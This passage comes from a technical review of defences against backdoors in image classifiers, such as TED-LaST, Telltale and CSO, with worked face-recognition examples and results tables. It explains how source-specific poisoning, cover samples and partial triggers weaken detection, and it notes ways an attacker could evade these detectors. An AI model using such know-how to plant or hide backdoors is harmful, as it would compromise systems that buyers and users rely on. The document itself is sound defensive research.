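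If Wang and colleagues' explanation also holds for activations, a backdoor far from clean data would survive retraining but be exposed to a distance test. Keeping it inside the tube would let it pass that test but make it easier to remove by retraining. A defender could therefore retrain the network on clean data and then run TED++ on the result, a combination not tried in either paper.

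## Comparing inputs within one class, and detectors that use no ranking

TED is global both in its ranking, which ignores distance, and in its outlier detector, which is fitted to the trajectories of all classes together. The detector therefore applies the same standard of normal behaviour to every class, so a poisoned photograph that the network identifies as the chief executive can pass if its trajectory looks like that of a clean photograph of anybody.

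Suppose clean photographs of the chief executive have an average rank of 2 at layer 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Two brothers in the sales department look alike, so clean photographs of either one often have ranks of 15 or more at that layer. Across all employees, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 6. A poisoned photograph with a rank of 15 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average for all employees, but 13 standard deviations above the average for the chief executive.

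TED++ uses a distance limit but still has this problem, because it also pools the trajectories of all classes. Comparing inputs within one class doesn't solve the distance problem, because a distant activation with rank 1 at every layer looks normal whichever class it is compared with.

In June 2025, Mo and colleagues proposed a class-by-class version of TED called TED-LaST. LaST stands for "laundry" (cover samples), "slow release" (partial triggers) and "target mapping" (the use of several target classes).

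### How far a trajectory travels

The case for a class-by-class comparison rests on a quantity called cumulative topological distance (CTD), which is the sum of the changes in rank from one layer to the next:

CTD(x) = |R_2(x) − R_1(x)| + |R_3(x) − R_2(x)| + … + |R_N(x) − R_{N−1}(x)|.

In the earlier invented example, the clean photograph of the chief executive had ranks of 7, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so its CTD is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6. The photograph of the administrator in the sunglasses had ranks of 34, 41, 58, 46, 12 and 1, so its CTD is 7 + 17 + 12 + 34 + 11 = 81.

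Mo and colleagues plotted the CTD of poisoned inputs and of clean inputs that the network assigned to the same target class. The poisoned inputs had higher values in every attack plotted, including source-specific ones with cover samples and partial triggers. This would be expected if poisoned inputs start near one class and end near another.

CTD would still make a poor detector. A poisoned photograph that stays at rank 40 until the last layer and then drops to 1 has a CTD of 39, while a clean one that alternates between 12 and 1 over six layers has a CTD of 55. TED-LaST uses CTD to motivate its method and to pick out the poisoned inputs that move least, but not to flag inputs.

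### How TED-LaST works

1. Compute the rank of each clean input at each layer, as in TED.
2. At each layer, draw a graph that links every clean activation to its √n nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clean inputs.
3. For each class, measure how well this graph separates the class from all the others, and turn the result into a weight between 0 and 1 for that layer.
4. Multiply the ranks by the weights.
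5. For each class, fit a separate PCA outlier detector to the clean inputs that the network assigns to that class, with a threshold that rejects 5% of them.
6. Judge a test input with the weights and the detector of its predicted class.

The measure in step 3 is modularity, which comes from the study of networks such as friendship groups. It compares the share of links that stay inside a group with the share one would expect if the links were random. Here there are two groups, the class in question and everything else. If the graph has M links, E_i of them lie inside group i, and k_i is the number of link ends in group i, then

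Q = Σ_i [ E_i / M − (k_i / 2M)² ].

Suppose there are 100 links, 20 of them between photographs of the chief executive, 70 between photographs of other people, and 10 between the two groups. The chief executive's photographs have 2 × 20 + 10 = 50 link ends and the others have 150, so

Q = (0.20 − 0.0625) + (0.70 − 0.5625) = 0.275.

With random links, only about six would join two photographs of the chief executive, and Q would be close to 0.

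The weight of a layer is (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min), where Q is the layer's modularity and Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest modularities across all layers. If three layers have modularities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.275, their weights are 0, 0.22 and 1. The layer with the lowest modularity always gets a weight of 0, so TED-LaST does not use it even if it separates the class fairly well.

TED-LaST uses the same PyOD outlier detector as TED, which by default divides each layer's values by their standard deviation. Within one class, every rank at a given layer has the same weight, so this division cancels the weight unless it is exactly 0. The weights can only work as described if the defender turns this standardisation off. Mo and colleagues don't mention doing so, but they probably did, because the weighted version had a higher AUROC than the unweighted one in their tests. The difference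 was largest for poisoned inputs with a low CTD.

Step 5 has the same weakness as TED. It groups clean inputs by predicted class, so if the network mistakes a photograph of somebody else for the chief executive, that photograph becomes part of the standard for the chief executive. The defender knows the true labels and could leave these photographs out, but this would cause more false alarms on clean inputs that the network misclassifies.

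### Results on source-specific attacks

The table gives TED-LaST's F1 scores on the attacks with two source classes and two target classes. For ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the team used a 101-layer network.

| Techniques used in training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cover samples nor partial triggers | 95.5% | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| Cover samples | 94.6% | 97.4% | 95.4% |
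| Partial triggers | 88.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Both | 91.0% | 97.2% | 95.5% |

On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST outperforms TED by 11.3 percentage points against cover samples alone and by 23.9 points against both techniques. Judging by the precision and F1 scores, TED-LaST caught about 89% of poisoned inputs in the second case, while TED caught just over half.

The GTSRB scores are weak evidence about which method is better. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs, a detector that catches every poisoned input and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has an F1 of 97.6%. TED already reached 97.2% against cover samples on GTSRB, so TED-LaST had almost no room to improve on it.

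The CIFAR-10 networks were also rather inaccurate. The one with both techniques classified only 79.1% of clean images correctly, so many misclassified images probably went into the standards for each class. TED-LaST still did well, but its scores might differ on a network accurate enough to deploy. Mo and colleagues don't give a separate false positive rate for harmless triggered images, such as those of a colleague in the sunglasses.

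The clearest evidence for separate standards comes from an experiment on two source-agnostic attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Mo and colleagues first fitted the outlier detector only to clean inputs of the predicted class, then added other classes one at a time. The AUROC was highest with the predicted class alone. Adding the first unrelated class lowered it most, and each further class lowered it less. Every added class also gave the detector more data, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline. They didn't repeat the experiment on a source-specific attack, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

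An attacker who knows about TED-LaST could target an employee whose clean photographs have very uneven trajectories. The standard for that employee is loose, so a poisoned photograph can pass as clean more easily.

### The need for clean data

Mo and colleagues used 200 clean inputs per class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At that rate, an office with 50 employees would need 10,000 labelled photographs. Even in GTSRB, the rarest signs have only about 250 training images each.

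A much smaller set would probably not work. With five inputs per class, each detector has only five trajectories to learn from. These vary in at most four directions, while a trajectory in a 20-layer network has about 20 numbers. A threshold also can't be set to reject 5% of five inputs, since that is less than one input. TED avoids these problems by pooling classes, which gives the defender more data to estimate a standard but makes that standard fit each class less closely.

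TED-LaST has no distance limit. In their main tests, Le and colleagues compared TED++ with TED, IBD-PSC, STRIP and SCALE-UP, but not with TED-LaST. In separate papers, TED-LaST had an F1 of 93.7% against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 with 200 clean inputs per class, and TED++ had 89.1% with five. But TED's F1 on that attack was 69.4% in one paper and 3.7% in the other, so the two tests were clearly not equally hard, and these scores can't replace a direct comparison.

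A defender could in principle combine the two repairs by giving the worst rank to activations outside the tube, as TED++ does, and then judging the resulting trajectory against its predicted class alone. The second step would again need far more clean data than TED++ does.

### Telltale: how the loss of each training sample changes

A defender who has the training data can look for the attack samples without ranking neighbours. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Telltale for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it. Telltale tracks each training sample's loss over time. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the sample's label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.69 when p is 50%.

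Some earlier defences assume that poisoned samples are unusually easy to learn and so have a low loss early in training. Gao and colleagues found that this holds for source-agnostic backdoors with a simple patch. With a source-specific backdoor, the losses of poisoned and clean samples overlapped, and the poisoned samples often had the higher loss. This makes sense because the network can't learn the attack samples from the sunglasses alone. Poisoned and clean losses also fluctuated differently between passes through the data, most clearly after the network had converged.

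Telltale uses these fluctuations as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspicious data and record the loss of every sample after each pass, or epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the validation loss levels off.
3. Compress what remains with an LSTM encoder, a small network for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence by the strength and timing of its slow and fast fluctuations.
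5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, and remove the samples that stand apart.

The Fourier transform distinguishes sequences that contain the same losses in a different order. For the losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, the transform has a strength of 0.4 at the fastest frequency and 0 at the next one down. For 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, those strengths are 0 and 0.28. Without the transform, Telltale's false positive rate on a source-agnostic attack rose from 0.17% to 40.10%.

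The table shows its results on source-specific attacks with cover samples.

| Dataset and network | Attack samples caught | Clean samples wrongly flagged | Leakage of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 97.35% | 0.31% | 2.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.55% | 0.45% | 3.21% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.15% | 0.18% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 | 98.65% | 0.75% | 14.13% |

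The low false positive rates matter more than the high detection rates. In the first test, 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) were attack samples. Telltale flagged about 487 of them and about 150 clean images, for a precision of 76%. A detector that flagged 5% of the clean images would have a precision of at most 17% on the same data. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, few enough that a company could probably accept losing them.

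The 13 missed attack samples are probably harmless, but this isn't certain because Gao and colleagues don't report training a new network on the cleaned data. The test also included 1,000 cover samples. If the team counted these as clean, the false positive count suggests that most of them remained, and they would keep training the network to ignore the trigger.

Telltale needs no clean reference set, unlike CT and ASSET, the two newer methods in the comparison. On a source-specific attack, CT did nearly as well as Telltale, catching 96.80% of attack samples and wrongly flagging 2.35% of clean samples. ASSET caught 73.38% and wrongly flagged 37.52%.

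Telltale requires the defender to have the training data and train a network on it, so it can't help a company that downloads a finished face recognition model. It also can't stop an attacker like the one behind SSDT, who controls the training run and has no reason to hand over the data. Gao and colleagues found that it caught 95.33% of attack samples from Adap-Blend, but that attack tries to hide poisoned activations. An attack that imitates the loss fluctuations of clean samples would be a harder test.

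### CSO: searching a model while suppressing ordinary features

A buyer who has only the finished model can instead search it for a backdoored class. MMBD, an existing detector, constructs an artificial input for each class that maximises the gap between that class's score and the next highest score. If one class allows a much larger gap than the rest, MMBD reports it as the backdoor's target. But some classes have large gaps simply because they are easy to recognise.

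Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their mixed-label attack, removes this source of confusion. Suppose a network scores each class by a weighted sum of three features. One employee has a very distinctive face, with weights of (10, 0, 0). The chief executive has weights of (0, 6, 3), where the 6 comes from their ordinary appearance and the 3 from the backdoor.

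For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score for a class equals the length of its weight vector. That length is 10 for the distinctive employee and √(36 + 9) ≈ 6.7 for the chief executive, so a search for the highest score picks the wrong person. CSO searches only inputs at right angles to the clean images of the class under test. The distinctive employee's highest score then falls to 0, while the chief executive's falls to 3 and becomes the outlier.

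Real networks are not linear, so CSO approximates this. For each class, it uses a few clean images to learn a mask over the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The mask keeps the features that the network needs to recognise the class and excludes the others. If J is the gap that MMBD maximises, the search now maximises

J − λ × C,

where C is the average cosine similarity between the artificial input's features and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. Yang and colleagues set λ to 400. They also added the penalty to Neural Cleanse and to PT-RED, a detector that searches for the smallest change that turns one class into another.

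In principle, this should also work when the trigger affects only the administrator. The search builds its input from scratch, so it can combine the sunglasses with features of the administrator's face instead of having to find a pattern that works on everybody.

The next table shows how often MMBD both detected a mixed-label backdoor and identified the right target, without and with CSO. The last row shows how often it reported no backdoor in a network that had none.

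| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source | GTSRB, seven sources | TinyImageNet, seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 40% / 70% | 40% / 58% | 60% / 66% |
| Chessboard | 0% / 66% | 10% / 44% | 0% / 30% |
| Single pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 20% / 94% | 38% / 68% | 30% / 68% |
| Blended patch | 12% / 78% | 68% / 92% | 46% / 80% |
| No backdoor | 86% / 96% | 76% / 86% | 78% / 88% |

CSO improved every figure, but each percentage comes from ten networks with five searches per network, so a ten-point difference can come from a single network. Some gains are also modest in practice, since a detector that misses 70% of chessboard backdoors on TinyImageNet gives a buyer little assurance.

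Cover samples make CSO's task harder. Yang and colleagues also ran CSO on the CIFAR-10 networks from their experiment with different numbers of cover samples:

| Cover samples | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors detected by MMBD with CSO | 96% | 76% | 70% | 62% | 46% |

With 150 cover samples, CSO missed more than half of the backdoors, even though the attack still worked well. This is probably because cover samples make the network rely less on the trigger itself, which leaves a weaker signal for the search to find. Detection also varied by network type. Against the patch attack with 50 cover samples, it was 70% on ResNet-18 but only 36% on VGG-16 and 20% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

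CSO has the advantage of needing little data. Ten clean images per class were enough for these results. Using five lowered detection of the patch attack only from 70% to 68%, and mislabelling 30% of the images lowered detection only to 66%. The defender also needs the model's weights, because the search uses gradients.

CSO suppresses features of the target class, so it might miss triggers made from those features, such as those in the content version of CASSOCK. Yang and colleagues tested a similar trigger, using pieces of a dog's face for the class "dog". Detection stayed at 90% or higher even when the pieces were plainly visible, but this attack was not source-specific.

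The search identifies only the target class, so an office that wants to keep using a suspicious model would still need an input-level detector such as TED++.

### Isolate Trigger

Trigger reconstruction has another difficulty in face recognition, where a search for a pattern that makes people look like the chief executive may produce the chief executive's face. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, therefore reverse the search. They change each clean image to look less like its own class, without choosing a target, and record which class the network assigns to it next and how quickly. If the network soon classifies photographs of the administrator as the chief executive, that pair of classes is suspicious. The method needs one search per image rather than one for each possible target.

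In a second stage, the defender reconstructs the trigger by making small changes to an image and comparing how strongly the suspicious network and a clean reference network respond. Ordinary facial features affect both networks, so subtracting one response from the other should leave mainly the trigger. The defender then retrains the suspicious network on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger.

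This requires the model's weights and enough clean images to train the reference network. The second requirement could be a serious obstacle, because someone who can train a good clean network may not need the suspicious one.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on CASSOCK with the PubFig faces, where it had an accuracy of 99% and found 99% of the backdoored classes. Retraining then reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.22%. But Neural Cleanse, which missed nearly all of TaCT's target classes, found 95% of the backdoored classes in this test. Sun and colleagues don't report leakage, meaning how often the trigger worked on people outside the source classes. If it often did, this backdoor would have been unusually easy to find.

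A harder test combined four triggers in one face recognition network. Each trigger had its own target, and all four also sent a small group of classes to one shared target. The method found 89.4% of the backdoored classes, but the mixture of attacks makes it impossible to tell how well it did on the source-specific part.

Isolate Trigger also finds triggers in networks that nobody has attacked. On a clean PubFig network, it produced a pattern that caused 90.48% of faces to be classified as one person. Sun and colleagues call this a natural backdoor and recommend repairing it, which is sensible if the network controls a door lock. But for a buyer checking whether the seller tampered with the model, the result is a false alarm.
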